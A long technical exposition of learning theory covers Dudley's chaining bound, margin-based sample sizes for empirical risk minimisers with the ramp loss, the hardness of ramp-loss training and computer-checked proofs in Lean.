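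The radius γ/2 stays fixed as ε shrinks, because the two sides of the comparison use losses whose margin thresholds differ by γ, and this gap absorbs the approximation error. The drawback is that the learner's error is then bounded relative to the smallest fraction of margins below γ that any network in the class achieves. This fraction is never smaller than the best ramp risk in the class and may be much larger.

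When the same loss appears on both sides of a guarantee, as it does for the ramp loss, the covering radius must shrink with ε. For the squared loss and functions with values between 0 and 1, Anthony and Bartlett bound the probability of a gap above ε by 4·N₁(ε/16, 2m)·exp(−ε²m/32), where the covering number N₁ uses the mean absolute difference as its distance. For classes of finite pseudo-dimension d (the real-valued counterpart of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension), this gives a sample size of order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². Chaining removes the factor ln(1/ε), which comes from covering the class at a radius proportional to ε.

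### The chain

Chaining approximates each function using successively finer covers and applies Massart's lemma to each refinement separately. The proof below follows Srebro and Sridharan's *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* (2010), which takes much of it from lecture notes by Peter Bartlett.

1. Fix the radii α₀ = 1/2, α₁ = 1/4, α₂ = 1/8 and so on, halving each time. For each j ≥ 1, take a smallest cover of G at radius α_j and let ĝ_j be its nearest member to g. Let ĝ₀ be the zero function, which is within 1/2 of every g because the shifted losses lie between −1/2 and 1/2.

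2. Stop at some index n and write g as a telescoping sum:

   g = (g − ĝ_n) + Σ (ĝ_j − ĝ_{j−1}), with j from 1 to n.

   The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so each part can have its own bound.

3. The remainder g − ĝ_n has length at most α_n, and by Cauchy–Schwarz it contributes at most α_n.

4. Each link ĝ_j − ĝ_{j−1} is short. By the triangle inequality through g, its length is at most α_j + α_{j−1} = 3α_j. There are at most N(α_j)·N(α_{j−1}) possible links at this level, and hence at most N(α_j)². Massart's lemma with r = 3α_j bounds the contribution by

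   3α_j · √( 4·ln N(α_j) / m ) = 6α_j · √( ln N(α_j) / m ).

5. Since α_j = 2(α_j − α_{j+1}), this contribution equals 12/√m times the area of a rectangle that stands on the interval from α_{j+1} to α_j and has height √(ln N(α_j)). Covering numbers grow as the radius shrinks, so the rectangle lies under the curve √(ln N(ν)). Adding the links gives at most (12/√m) times the area under the curve from α_{n+1} to 1/2.

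6. Given a cutoff α below 1/4, let n be the largest index with α_n > 2α. Then α_{n+1} ≤ 2α, so the remainder α_n is at most 4α. Also α_{n+1} = α_n/2 > α, so starting the integral at α can only enlarge it.

The result is Dudley's bound in its truncated form:

Rad_S(G) ≤ 4α + (12/√m) · ∫ √( ln N(ν) ) dν, with ν from α to 1/2.

If α is 1/4 or more, the first term is at least 1 and the inequality is trivially true. The bound holds for every α, so one can choose the α that makes it smallest.

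The constant in front of the integral varies in the literature. The argument above supports 12, but *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) has 10. Its proof bounds the squared length of a link by 2α_j² + 2α_{j−1}², which is 10α_j², but the next line has 6α_j².

The second term of the one-radius bound is also √2/√m times the area of a rectangle with width 1/2 and height √(ln N(α)). This rectangle uses the height at the finest scale, α, for every scale up to 1/2. Chaining replaces its area with the area under the curve of √(ln N) against scale, but has a larger constant.

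This explains the middle terms of the bound by Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani that the proof is working towards. These terms, 16α and (24/√m)·√(ln N_U(γα, F, m)), are four times 4α and (6/√m)·√(ln N_U(γα, F, m)). The factor 6 is 12 times the width 1/2, so they replaced the integral with the rectangle that contains it, which gives up the whole benefit of chaining. The one-radius argument, with the same factor of four, gives 4α and about (2.8/√m)·√(ln N_U(γα, F, m)), which is smaller in both terms.

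### The cutoff and the upper limit

The original form of the bound sets α = 0, so the integral runs down to radius zero and must converge for the bound to be useful. If the metric entropy ln N(ν) grows like 1/ν² or faster as ν shrinks, √(ln N(ν)) grows at least like 1/ν and the integral is infinite. A positive cutoff α stops the chain at radius α and adds 4α to the bound to account for smaller radii.

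Setting the derivative of the bound with respect to α to zero gives the best cutoff. It is the radius at which

ln N(α) = m/9.

At radii where the entropy exceeds m/9, the class has so many distinguishable members relative to the number of examples that another link adds more to the bound than it removes. For classes described by a fixed number of parameters, the entropy reaches m/9 only at an exponentially small radius, and one can take α = 0.

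The chain starts at the radius where a single function covers the whole class, so that radius is the integral's upper limit. In general, it is the largest root mean square of any function in the class on the sample. For losses between 0 and 1 it would be 1, but subtracting 1/2 from every loss lowers it to 1/2. This shift doesn't change the complexity when it is defined without absolute values. Under the definition with absolute values, which Srebro and colleagues use, the shift adds at most 1/(2√m).

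Lowering the integral's upper limit can also improve the rate. Srebro and colleagues restrict the class to functions with average training loss at most r. If the loss never exceeds b, the root mean square of their losses is at most √(br), so the integral can stop there. For losses with a bounded second derivative, the excess risk then falls like 1/m, up to logarithms, when the best risk in the class is near zero and the complexity is of order 1/√m. The ramp loss does not qualify because it has corners. They argue that for losses with corners and norm-bounded classes, no rate faster than 1/√m is possible in general, even when some function in the class has zero loss. To get a faster margin bound, they replace the straight ramp with a piece of a cosine curve.

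Richard Dudley introduced the entropy integral in *The sizes of compact subsets of Hilbert space and continuity of Gaussian processes* (1967). It gave a sufficient condition for a random function with Gaussian values to be continuous, in terms of covers of the set on which the function is defined. Dudley's 1978 paper on central limit theorems for empirical measures dealt with averages of independent observations, the setting of learning theory. Srebro and colleagues credit the later version with a cutoff to Shahar Mendelson's 2002 work on Rademacher averages, and they also use ideas from a 2005 article by Koltchinskii and Panchenko. Others, including Kontorovich and Weiss in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2018), attach Dudley's name and the date 1967 to the version with the cutoff.

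### Rates for different kinds of class

How much chaining helps depends on how fast the metric entropy grows as the radius shrinks. Suppose that ln N(ν) = ν^(−p) for some p > 0. The link to the cover at radius α_j adds 6·α_j^(1−p/2)/√m to the bound. With a million examples, the links' contributions are as follows.

| Radius of the finer cover | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.0030 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
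| 1/8 | 0.0021 | 0.006 | 0.048 |
| 1/16 | 0.0015 | 0.006 | 0.096 |
| 1/32 | 0.0011 | 0.006 | 0.192 |

For p below 2, the contributions shrink by a constant factor from one link to the next, so their sum is at most a constant multiple of the coarsest link's contribution, however long the chain, and the complexity is of order 1/√m. At p = 2, every link contributes the same amount. The chain needs about log₂ √m links before the remainder is as small as 1/√m, so the total is of order ln m/√m. For p above 2, the finest link contributes the most, and the cutoff α determines the result. Setting α^(−p) = m/9 gives α = (9/m)^(1/p), and the bound is of that order.

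With one radius, the terms α and α^(−p/2)/√m are equal when α = m^(−1/(p+2)). The table omits constants, and its last two columns give the number of examples needed to reduce the complexity to ε.

| Metric entropy at radius ν | One radius | Chaining | Examples, one radius | Examples, chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w·ln(1/ν) | √(w·ln(m/w)/m) | √(w/m) | (w/ε²)·ln(1/ε) | w/ε² |
| ν^(−p), p < 2 | m^(−1/(p+2)) | m^(−1/2) | 1/ε^(p+2) | 1/ε² |
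| ν^(−2) | m^(−1/4) | m^(−1/2)·ln m | 1/ε⁴ | (1/ε²)·ln²(1/ε) |
| ν^(−p), p > 2 | m^(−1/(p+2)) | m^(−1/p) | 1/ε^(p+2) | 1/ε^p |

The first row describes classes with w adjustable parameters whose outputs vary smoothly with those parameters, so a fine grid of parameter values gives a cover. This continuity can fail in spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through timed pulses, because a small change in a negative weight can make a pulse disappear. In *Stable Learning Using Spiking Neural Networks Equipped With Affine Encoders and Decoders*, Neuman, Dold and Petersen (2024) restore continuity by allowing only positive weights between the spiking units, and obtain a sample size that grows linearly with the number of parameters.

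For this kind of entropy, the integral of √(ln(1/ν)) from 0 to 1/2 is 0.63, so chaining gives 7.5·√(w/m). Using a single radius α = √(w/m) gives √(w/m)·(1 + ½·√(ln(m/w))). The logarithm in the single-radius bound is under a square root and has a small constant, so the chaining bound is smaller only when there are more than 10⁷⁴ examples per parameter. For parametric classes, this form of chaining therefore improves the asymptotic rate but gives a worse bound at any realistic sample size.

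Chaining removes only the logarithm that comes from the radius. If the entropy also grows with the sample size, as in w·ln(m/ν), a factor √(ln m) remains. This often happens with covers in the worst-point distance. Anthony and Bartlett give a bound due to David Haussler that avoids it for classes of pseudo-dimension d. Under this bound, covering numbers in the mean absolute distance are of order d·(C/ν)^d for any sample size. For values in an interval of length 1, the squared difference is at most the absolute difference, so a cover at radius ν² in that distance is also a cover at radius ν in the averaged distance. The entropy is then about 2d·ln(1/ν) plus terms that do not involve ν, and chaining gives a complexity of order √(d/m).

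A class can have an infinite pseudo-dimension and still belong to the second row. An example is the class of functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose total variation, the sum of all their rises and falls, is at most V. These functions can oscillate on any number of points if the oscillations are small enough, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite. But a function in the class can make only about V/ν oscillations of size ν. Anthony and Bartlett use this to derive a metric entropy of order V/ν, up to logarithms. This is the case p = 1, in which one radius gives m^(−1/3) and chaining gives m^(−1/2), again up to logarithms.

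The case p = 2 matters most for bounds based on the size of the weights. Srebro and colleagues show that any class whose worst-case complexity is at most √(R/m) for some constant R has a metric entropy of at most order R/ν², up to logarithms, at radii above the complexity itself. Linear functions with weight vectors of bounded length are an example. Chaining recovers the directly calculated bound for them, Bb/√m, up to a logarithm, whereas using one radius gives only m^(−1/4). If the covers are the only information available, as with many bounds for deep networks, chaining reduces the sample size from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that is a reduction from 100 million to 10,000, before constants and logarithms.

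Here too, the constants delay the benefit of chaining, but only to sample sizes that are still attainable. With entropy exactly 1/ν², the chaining bound with its best cutoff is (12/√m)·(1 + ln(√m/6)), and the one-radius bound is 2/(2m)^(1/4). The chaining bound is smaller from about six million examples. Summing the links directly instead of converting the sum to an integral lowers this threshold to about 300,000.

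Lipschitz functions of many variables belong to the last row. Kontorovich and Weiss study classifiers on inputs with a distance between them, where each score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Their measure of dimension D is the doubling dimension, meaning that 2^D balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball. To cover the class at radius ν, they first cover the input space, of diameter 1, with at most (16L/ν)^D small balls. Rounded values at the centres of the balls determine a function to within ν, so the number of functions needed is exponential in the number of balls. With k classes, the metric entropy is at most

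(16L/ν)^D · ln(5k/ν),

which corresponds to p = D apart from the logarithm.

They then apply the truncated bound. To simplify the integral, they replace ln(5k/ν) with the larger quantity ln(5k)/ν. This raises the exponent from D to D + 1 and gives a complexity of order L·(ln(5k)/m)^(1/(D+1)). Following the general rule, their cutoff is the radius at which this enlarged entropy equals m/9. The constant in their stated result, 2L, is too small for this argument, because with L = 1 and D = 3 the cutoff term 4α alone contributes a factor of 55. For input spaces that satisfy two further geometric conditions, they prove an entropy bound of order (L/ν)^D·ln k plus a term ln(1/ν). For D above 2, chaining turns this bound into a rate of m^(−1/D).

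With ten-dimensional inputs, chaining gives a rate of m^(−1/10), so halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many examples. Using a single covering radius gives m^(−1/12), and halving the bound then takes about four thousand times as many. Chaining removes a factor of 1/ε² from the sample size whenever p is above 2, but for large p the remaining 1/ε^p is the main obstacle.

### Removing the loss before or after chaining

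The transfer lemma and the contraction lemma lead to different integrals. Putting the transfer lemma into Dudley's bound and changing the variable of integration to u = γν gives

Rad_S(F_γ) ≤ 4α + (12/(γ√m)) · ∫ √( ln N_U(u, F, m) ) du, with u from γα to γ/2.

If we apply contraction first, we chain over the outputs themselves and multiply the result by 1/γ. Let B be the largest root mean square of the outputs on the sample. With the cutoff γα, the bound still has the term 4α and the factor 12/(γ√m) in front of the integral, but the integral now runs from γα to B.

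So the two bounds differ only in the part of the integral between γ/2 and B. When transfer comes first, scales coarser than γ/2 contribute nothing, because the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1 however far apart two outputs are. Contraction bounds the loss as if it kept rising at slope 1/γ over the whole range of outputs, so the integral still includes the coarser scales, weighted by 1/γ.

For parametric classes, most of the integral comes from the coarse scales, and the bound depends heavily on whether we transfer the cover to the ramp loss before chaining or apply contraction first. For example, with entropy w·ln(1/u), outputs between −1/2 and 1/2, and γ = 0.1, transferring first gives about 12·√(w/m), while applying contraction first gives about 75·√(w/m). As γ shrinks, the contraction-first bound grows like 1/γ, but the transfer-first bound grows only like √(ln(1/γ)), because its interval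 of integration shrinks in proportion to γ and offsets the 1/γ factor in front of the integral.

When the entropy at scale u is u^(−p) with p below 2, applying transfer first gives a factor γ^(−p/2), while applying contraction first again gives 1/γ. For functions of bounded variation, where p = 1, these factors are 10 and 100 at γ = 0.01. When p is 2 or more, the fine scales contribute at least as much to the integral as the coarse ones. Both orders then give a factor 1/γ, up to logarithms, so the order matters little.

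Contraction is better than chaining when one can bound the complexity of the outputs without covers, as for linear functions with bounded weights, because it avoids the logarithm that chaining adds at p = 2.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives bounds with both kinds of margin dependence. It studies classifiers that apply a linear function to a numerical representation of a text, and it subtracts from each margin an estimate of how far a small paraphrase could lower it. Let d be the dimension of the representation, W the bound on the weights, R the bound on the length of the representations and ρ the margin. Ignoring constants and the effect of paraphrases, the covering bound adds √(d·ln(WR/ρ)/m) to the training margin error, and the Rademacher complexity bound adds WR/(ρ√m). With d = 1,000, the Rademacher bound is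 smaller when WR/ρ = 10 (10/√m against 48/√m), and the covering bound is smaller when WR/ρ = 100 (68/√m against 100/√m).

Their covering bound uses the older argument, which fixes the radius at a fraction of the margin. Kontorovich and Weiss use both an argument of this kind and chaining. Writing the margin as γ = 1/L and ignoring factors in ln k, they obtain a bound of order (1/γ)·m^(−1/(D+1)) from chaining and one of order γ^(−D/2)·m^(−1/2) from a single fixed radius, and they take the smaller of the two. With D = 10 and γ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the fixed-radius bound falls below 1 at 10 billion examples and the chaining bound at 100 billion.

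## From a uniform bound to a sample size for empirical risk minimisers

Symmetrisation and chaining bound the gap between risk and empirical risk for every function in the class at once. A short argument turns this uniform bound into a PAC guarantee for the function the learner returns, and solving the resulting inequality for m gives the sample size.

### From the whole class to the chosen function

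Suppose that |R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ ε/2 holds for every f in F on the sample at hand. Let f̂ be the empirical risk minimiser and f any other function in F. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(f) + ε/2 ≤ R(f) + ε.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because f̂ has the lowest training loss. Since f was arbitrary, R(f̂) ≤ inf R + ε. So a sample large enough for uniform convergence to within ε/2 is also large enough for learning to within ε, with the same δ. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani state the lemma in this form.

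Kandasamy also bounds the expected excess risk over samples. If the gap is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected excess risk is at most 2t + δ, because the loss lies between 0 and 1 and so the excess risk on the remaining samples is at most 1.

### A leaner argument

The lemma applies uniform convergence twice, but only the first use needs it. The function f̂ depends on the sample, so its gap requires a bound for the whole class. The best function in the class, f*, depends only on the distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single function is enough. (If no function attains the lowest risk, take one that comes as close as desired.)

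Let s = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the one-sided bound from symmetrisation gives R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + 2·Rad_m(F_γ) + s. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, Hoeffding's inequality gives R̂(f*) ≤ R(f*) + s. Since R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*), with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f̂) ≤ inf R + 2·Rad_m(F_γ) + 2s.

Combining the two-sided bound with the lemma gives 4·Rad_m(F_γ) + 2s. The more direct argument halves the complexity term, which cuts the required sample size to a quarter if the complexity falls like 1/√m.

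The saving is larger when the excess risk is averaged over samples. The expected value of R̂(f*) is R(f*), so the expected excess risk is at most 2·Rad_m(F_γ), with no confidence term. At 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, Kandasamy's version has twice the complexity term plus a confidence term of 0.043.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani use the factor 4, and 6s in place of 2s. They state their uniform bound only for functions whose loss on the sample is lower than their true loss, although their lemma needs the bound in both directions. The leaner argument needs only the direction they state, so their theorem still holds, with slack in the constants.

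### When the minimum is only approximate

If the training loss of f̂ exceeds the lowest in the class by at most η, the middle step becomes R̂(f̂) ≤ R̂(f*) + η, and η appears as an extra term in the final bound. We need to allow η > 0 even in theory, because an exact minimiser may not exist. For example, take the functions x → s(ax), where s is the sigmoid running from −1/2 to 1/2, with γ = 0.5 and a single positive example at x = 1. The ramp loss is 1 − 2s(a), which approaches 0 as a grows but never reaches it.

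Nobody knows the lowest training loss for a large network, so η isn't known exactly. But the ramp loss is never negative, so η is at most the training ramp loss of f̂. For example, a network with training ramp loss 0.02 is within 0.02 of the minimum, regardless of how it was found.

### The assembled bound

Putting Dudley's bound and the transferred covers into the leaner inequality gives the full theorem. For any α between 0 and 1/2, with probability at least 1 − δ,

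R(f̂) ≤ inf R + 8α + (24/√m) · ∫ √( ln N_U(γν, F, m) ) dν + √( 2·ln(2/δ)/m ) + η, where ν runs from α to 1/2.

Suppose first that the entropy does not depend on m and that its square root has a finite integral J from 0 to 1/2. Then α can be 0, and the terms other than η add up to at most ε once

m ≥ ( 24J + √(2·ln(2/δ)) )² / ε².

For a class with w parameters J is a constant times √w, so the sample size is of order (w + ln(1/δ))/ε².

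If the entropy grows with m, m appears on both sides of the inequality. One can start from a guess for m, compute the integral, solve for a new m and repeat. The iteration converges within a few rounds when the entropy grows only logarithmically in m.

### A worked example

Suppose that ln N_U(γν, F, m) ≤ w·ln(10/ν) for a network with w weights, and that twice the complexity should be at most 0.05. With α = 0, the substitution t = ln(10/ν) and an integration by parts give

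∫ √(ln(10/ν)) dν = 10 · ∫ √t·e^(−t) dt = 0.865 + 0.127 = 0.993,

where ν runs from 0 to 1/2 and t from ln 20 upwards. The condition is then 24 · 0.993 · √(w/m) ≤ 0.05, so √(m/w) must be at least 477, and m ≈ 2.3 × 10⁵ · w.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani replace the integrand by its largest value, the one at ν = α. Twice the complexity is then at most

8α + 12·√( w·ln(10/α)/m ),

and α can no longer be 0. The best choice is α = 0.000285, where ln(10/α) = 10.47. The first term uses up 0.0023 of the allowed 0.05, and the second must fit into the remaining 0.0477. This requires m ≈ (12·√10.47/0.0477)² · w, or about 6.6 × 10⁵ · w. With the factor 4 of their printed theorem in place of 2, the requirement becomes 2.8 × 10⁶ · w.

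Using a single covering radius instead of chaining requires a much smaller sample here. Doubling the one-radius bound for the shifted losses gives 2α + √(2w·ln(10/α)/m), and setting α = 0.0013 gives m ≈ 8.0 × 10³ · w.

| Bound on the complexity | Examples per weight |
|---|---|
| One radius, no chaining | 8.0 × 10³ |
| Chaining, full integral | 2.3 × 10⁵ |
| Chaining, integrand at its largest value | 6.6 × 10⁵ |
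| The same, with the printed factor of 4 | 2.8 × 10⁶ |

All four rows use the same covers, but the largest sample size is about 350 times the smallest. The rows fall in this order because chaining has large constants. For a network with a million weights, even the first row requires eight billion examples.

The confidence term hardly matters. With 1,000 weights and δ = 0.05, √(2·ln(2/δ)/m) is 0.001 at the sample size in the first row and 0.0002 at the sample size in the second.

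If the entropy bound were w·ln(10m/ν) instead, the full integral would give a sample size of about 1.4 × 10⁶ examples per weight for 1,000 weights and 1.9 × 10⁶ per weight for a million weights. The total sample size would then grow like w·ln w.

### Two guarantees from one proof

The assembled theorem compares the ERM with the best ramp risk in the class. Its first half, the one-sided uniform bound, is a guarantee of its own. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in F at once,

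error rate of f ≤ R̂(f) + 2·Rad_m(F_γ) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2m) ).

This bound holds for any network in the class, however it was trained, and requires measuring only the network's training ramp loss. A network with training ramp loss 0.04 and a gap of 0.05 has an error rate of at most 0.09. The bound does not show whether another network of the same design would have done better. The comparison with the best network in the class does address that, and it guarantees in advance that a given sample size will be enough, but it requires the learner to minimise (or nearly minimise) the training ramp loss.

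The comparison is also with the best *ramp risk*, whereas a user usually cares about the best error rate. For some classes the two benchmarks coincide. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani prove, for recurrent sigmoid networks with unbounded weights, that for every network in the class there is another whose ramp risk is at most the first one's error rate plus an arbitrarily small amount. Multiplying the weights into the output unit by a large constant leaves the predictions unchanged and pushes the outputs towards ±1/2. The outputs never go beyond ±1/2, so the result needs γ ≤ 1/2, a condition missing from their statement. Under that condition, the theorem bounds the ERM's error rate by the best error rate in the class plus ε.

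The same scaling works at any γ for networks with a linear output layer and unbounded weights, but the margin then has no meaning. Halving γ has the same effect as doubling every output, and the class already contains the doubled functions, so the class of ramp losses is the same for every γ. The margin matters only when the size of the outputs is limited.

### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

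The theorem holds for a γ fixed before the data arrive, and Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani treat it as a constant throughout. In practice one would rather pick γ after training, by looking at the margins and taking the value that gives the smallest bound. The theorem doesn't cover this, because each bound fails with probability up to δ, and picking the smallest makes it more likely that the chosen bound is one that fails.

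A union bound over a grid of margins repairs this. Take γ_k = 2^(−k) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and allow the k-th bound a failure probability of δ/((k+1)(k+2)). These probabilities add up to δ. For a γ in (0, 1] chosen later, use the largest grid value γ_k that does not exceed it, which is more than γ/2. The ramp loss at γ_k is at most the ramp loss at γ, because a steeper ramp lies lower. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in F and every γ in (0, 1],

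error rate of f ≤ R̂_γ(f) + 2·C(γ/2) + √( ln((k+1)(k+2)/δ)/(2m) ),

where R̂_γ is the training ramp loss at margin γ and C(γ/2) is the covering bound on the complexity at margin γ/2.

Choosing the margin from a grid weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, it increases the last term of the bound. At γ = 0.01, k is 7, and with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the term rises from 0.012 to 0.019. Second, it can halve the margin. In the worked example, halving changes ln(10/ν) to ln(20/ν), which raises the integral to 1.077 and the sample size by 18%. Where the complexity is proportional to 1/γ, as in bounds based on the size of the weights, halving the margin can double the complexity and quadruple the sample size. A finer grid reduces this second effect. If neighbouring grid values differ by 10%, the chosen margin shrinks by at most that much, and the last term at γ = 0.01 rises only to 0.023.

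A learner can also choose f and γ_k together by minimising the training ramp loss plus the two penalty terms. The error rate of the chosen f is then at most the best ramp risk at γ_k plus the penalties at γ_k, for every γ_k in the grid, with one more Hoeffding term for the fixed comparison function.

### The cost of finding the minimiser

So far we have assumed that the learner already has f̂, but computing it can be hard because the ramp loss is not convex. For a linear classifier, the ramp loss of one example is a convex function of the weights (the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u/γ)) clipped at 1, so training means minimising a sum of clipped convex functions. That problem is NP-hard in general. *Minimizing Sum of Truncated Convex Functions and Its Applications* (2016) proves this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause has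 a solution, and *Minimizing a Sum of Clipped Convex Functions* (2019) proves it by a reduction from subset sum.

A scaling argument shows that minimising the ramp loss is NP-hard for linear classifiers with unbounded weights, which does not follow from the hardness of the whole family. If a weight vector misclassifies k of m examples, a large enough multiple of it has ramp loss exactly k/m. Minimising the ramp loss therefore means finding the half-space that classifies the most examples correctly. David Johnson and Franco Preparata proved in 1978 that this problem, which they called the densest hemisphere problem, is NP-hard.

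The problem becomes harder as the number of weights grows. The 2016 paper shows that for some common losses it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of weights is fixed. The method divides the space of weights into regions on which the objective is convex and solves one convex problem per region. For 1,000 examples in general position and a linear classifier without a bias term, there are 2,000 regions with two weights and about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. According to *Global minimization of a minimum of a finite collection of functions* (2024), the number of convex problems solved by plain enumeration is exponential in the number of terms, but under mild assumptions the problem can instead be written as a mixed-integer conic programme.

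NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ, which is still open. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, would have supported a stronger claim, but it was refuted in 2026. OpenAI published a faster algorithm that October, which Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and a second appeared in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Arguments that use the 3-SAT reduction to derive an exponential running time for clipped losses therefore no longer hold, but the NP-hardness result is unaffected. The new algorithms do not make ramp-loss training practical. Fortnow points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives no improvement for subset sum, where the best method still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

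A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so its training problem is outside the clipped convex family, but it can still be easier to solve. A network that classifies every training example with margin γ has ramp loss 0 and is an exact minimiser, and gradient descent can often train a wide network to this point. However, if the class can fit every labelling of the sample with margin γ, its Rademacher complexity is 1/2 and the bound is useless. The theorem therefore tends to be least useful for the networks that are easiest to train to zero ramp loss.

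### Networks trained on cross-entropy

In practice the training loss is usually cross-entropy, which for two labels is ln(1 + e^(−u)) at margin u. Using it in place of the ramp loss does little harm when the training cross-entropy is small, because for γ up to 2·ln 2, or about 1.39, the ramp loss is at most the cross-entropy divided by ln 2. At margins below 0, the ramp loss is 1 and this scaled cross-entropy is at least 1. At u = 0 the scaled cross-entropy equals 1 and has slope −0.72, and because it is convex it never falls below the line 1 − u/γ if that line is at least as steep. A network with average training cross-entropy 0.01 thus has training ramp loss at most about 0.0144, which exceeds the ERM's by no more than that amount.

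When the class cannot fit the data well, minimising the two losses may give very different functions. Take the functions x → ax for real a, and ten training examples, of which nine are positive at x = 0.1 and one is negative at x = 1. Any positive slope classifies the nine positive examples correctly, and with a ≥ 10γ the average ramp loss is 0.1, the lowest possible. The cross-entropy is lowest at a ≈ −0.18, which misclassifies those nine. The single example at x = 1 outweighs them because cross-entropy keeps growing with the size of the mistake, while the ramp loss stops at 1. Here η is at least 0.8, so the comparison with the best function in the class gives no useful guarantee for the cross-entropy minimiser. The bound on its error rate in terms of its own training ramp loss still holds, but that loss is at least 0.9.

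### Ramp risk and the error rate

Whether a learner that minimises the ramp risk also comes close to the lowest error rate depends on the class. It does if the class contains every measurable function. The lowest ramp risk then equals the lowest error rate, and since any function's ramp risk is at least its error rate, its excess error rate is at most its excess ramp risk. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe developed a general method for inequalities of this kind in 2006.

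Smooth losses give a weaker guarantee on the error rate than ramp loss does. Zhong (2025) reports in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that, for cross-entropy measured in bits, the excess error rate is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess of 0.01 in ramp risk guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.01, but the same excess in cross-entropy guarantees only 0.14. Zhong proves that the square root is unavoidable near zero for smooth losses of this type. The bound becomes linear again if the probability of a positive label stays a fixed distance from 1/2 at every input. If that distance is at least 0.25, an excess cross-entropy of 0.01 bits guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.027.

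Real classes are restricted, and for them Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds in 2022, where H is the hypothesis class. These contain an extra quantity, the minimizability gap M, which is the lowest risk in the class minus the average, over inputs, of the lowest risk that functions in the class could achieve at each input separately. For the ramp loss and linear functions w·x + b with |b| ≤ B, Zhong's bound reads

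err(f) − inf err + M_err ≤ (γ/min(B, γ)) · ( R(f) − inf R + M_ramp ),

where err is the error rate. For networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, ΛB takes the place of B, with Λ the limit on the sum of the absolute output weights. The bias appears because at x = 0 it is all that the function can output. If B is a tenth of γ, the factor is 10.

Zhong shows that this factor is the best possible for a bound that holds for all distributions. When B ≥ γ, however, the inequality reduces to err(f) ≤ R(f), because the best ramp loss and the best error rate at each input are equal and the terms involving them cancel. Zhong calls such bounds trivial, though still the tightest available. According to *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024), the gaps vanish when the class contains all measurable functions or when the problem is realisable, meaning that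 the class can fit the distribution perfectly. Otherwise the gap for the ramp loss can allow a large excess error.

A ramp minimiser can have a much higher error rate than the best function in its class. Consider the slope functions with slopes between −1 and 1, and set γ = 1. Let 90% of the distribution be positive examples at x = 0.1 and the other 10% negative examples at x = 1. Slope 1 has ramp risk 0.91 and error rate 0.1, while slope −1, the ramp minimiser, has ramp risk 0.90 and error rate 0.9. The lowest ramp losses at the two inputs, taken separately, are 0.9 and 0, which average 0.81, so M_ramp is 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09. M_err is 0.1, because each input taken separately allows zero error. At every input the class can produce an output of size at least 0.1, so the factor in Zhong's general theorem is 1/0.1 = 10. The ramp minimiser has excess error 0.8 and excess ramp risk 0, so the theorem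 gives 0.8 + 0.1 ≤ 10 · (0 + 0.09), which holds with equality. For any γ below 0.9, the ramp minimiser has a positive slope and the lowest error rate in the class, so the margin γ has to suit the size of the outputs that the class can produce.

The ramp loss has a clearer advantage when the goal is a low error rate under small adversarial changes to the input. Training then uses the largest loss over all permitted changes. Zhong proves that, under mild assumptions on the class, convex losses and the sigmoid loss have no useful H-consistency bound in this setting, but the ramp loss has one for linear functions and for networks with one hidden layer.

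## Computer-checked proofs of the steps

Some of the published arguments behind the sample-size bound contain slips, such as the faulty derivation of the constant 10 in Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari's version of Dudley's bound. A proof assistant such as Lean can catch such slips. Mathematicians write the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems.

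### Symmetrisation, concentration and chaining

Sonoda and colleagues posted their Lean 4 proofs in 2025 and published them at the 2026 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP). They prove symmetrisation and McDiarmid's inequality, then combine the two to bound the largest gap between expected and average loss over a class. The published version also includes Dudley's bound with a cutoff, where the constants are 4 for the cutoff term and 12 for the integral. They test the general theorem by deriving bounds for linear functions, limiting either the Euclidean length of the weight vector or the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

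### The supremum over an uncountable class

The largest gap can fail to be measurable even when every function in the class is measurable. For example, let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1], and let A be a subset of [0, 1] that has no well-defined length (such sets exist). For each a in A, let g_a be 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. Every g_a is measurable and has expected value 0. With a single example z, the largest gap |E g_a − Ê g_a| is 1 if z lies in A and 0 otherwise, so its expected value would be the length of A, which is undefined.

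Countable classes do not have this problem, because the supremum of countably many measurable functions is measurable. Sonoda and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for countable classes first, then extend it to classes that depend continuously on a parameter. The extension works because the supremum over a countable dense set of parameters equals the supremum over the whole class.

For a network with real weights, the weight settings with rational entries form a countable dense set. The 0-1 loss doesn't meet the condition that the loss be continuous in the weights, since an arbitrarily small change in a weight can flip a prediction.

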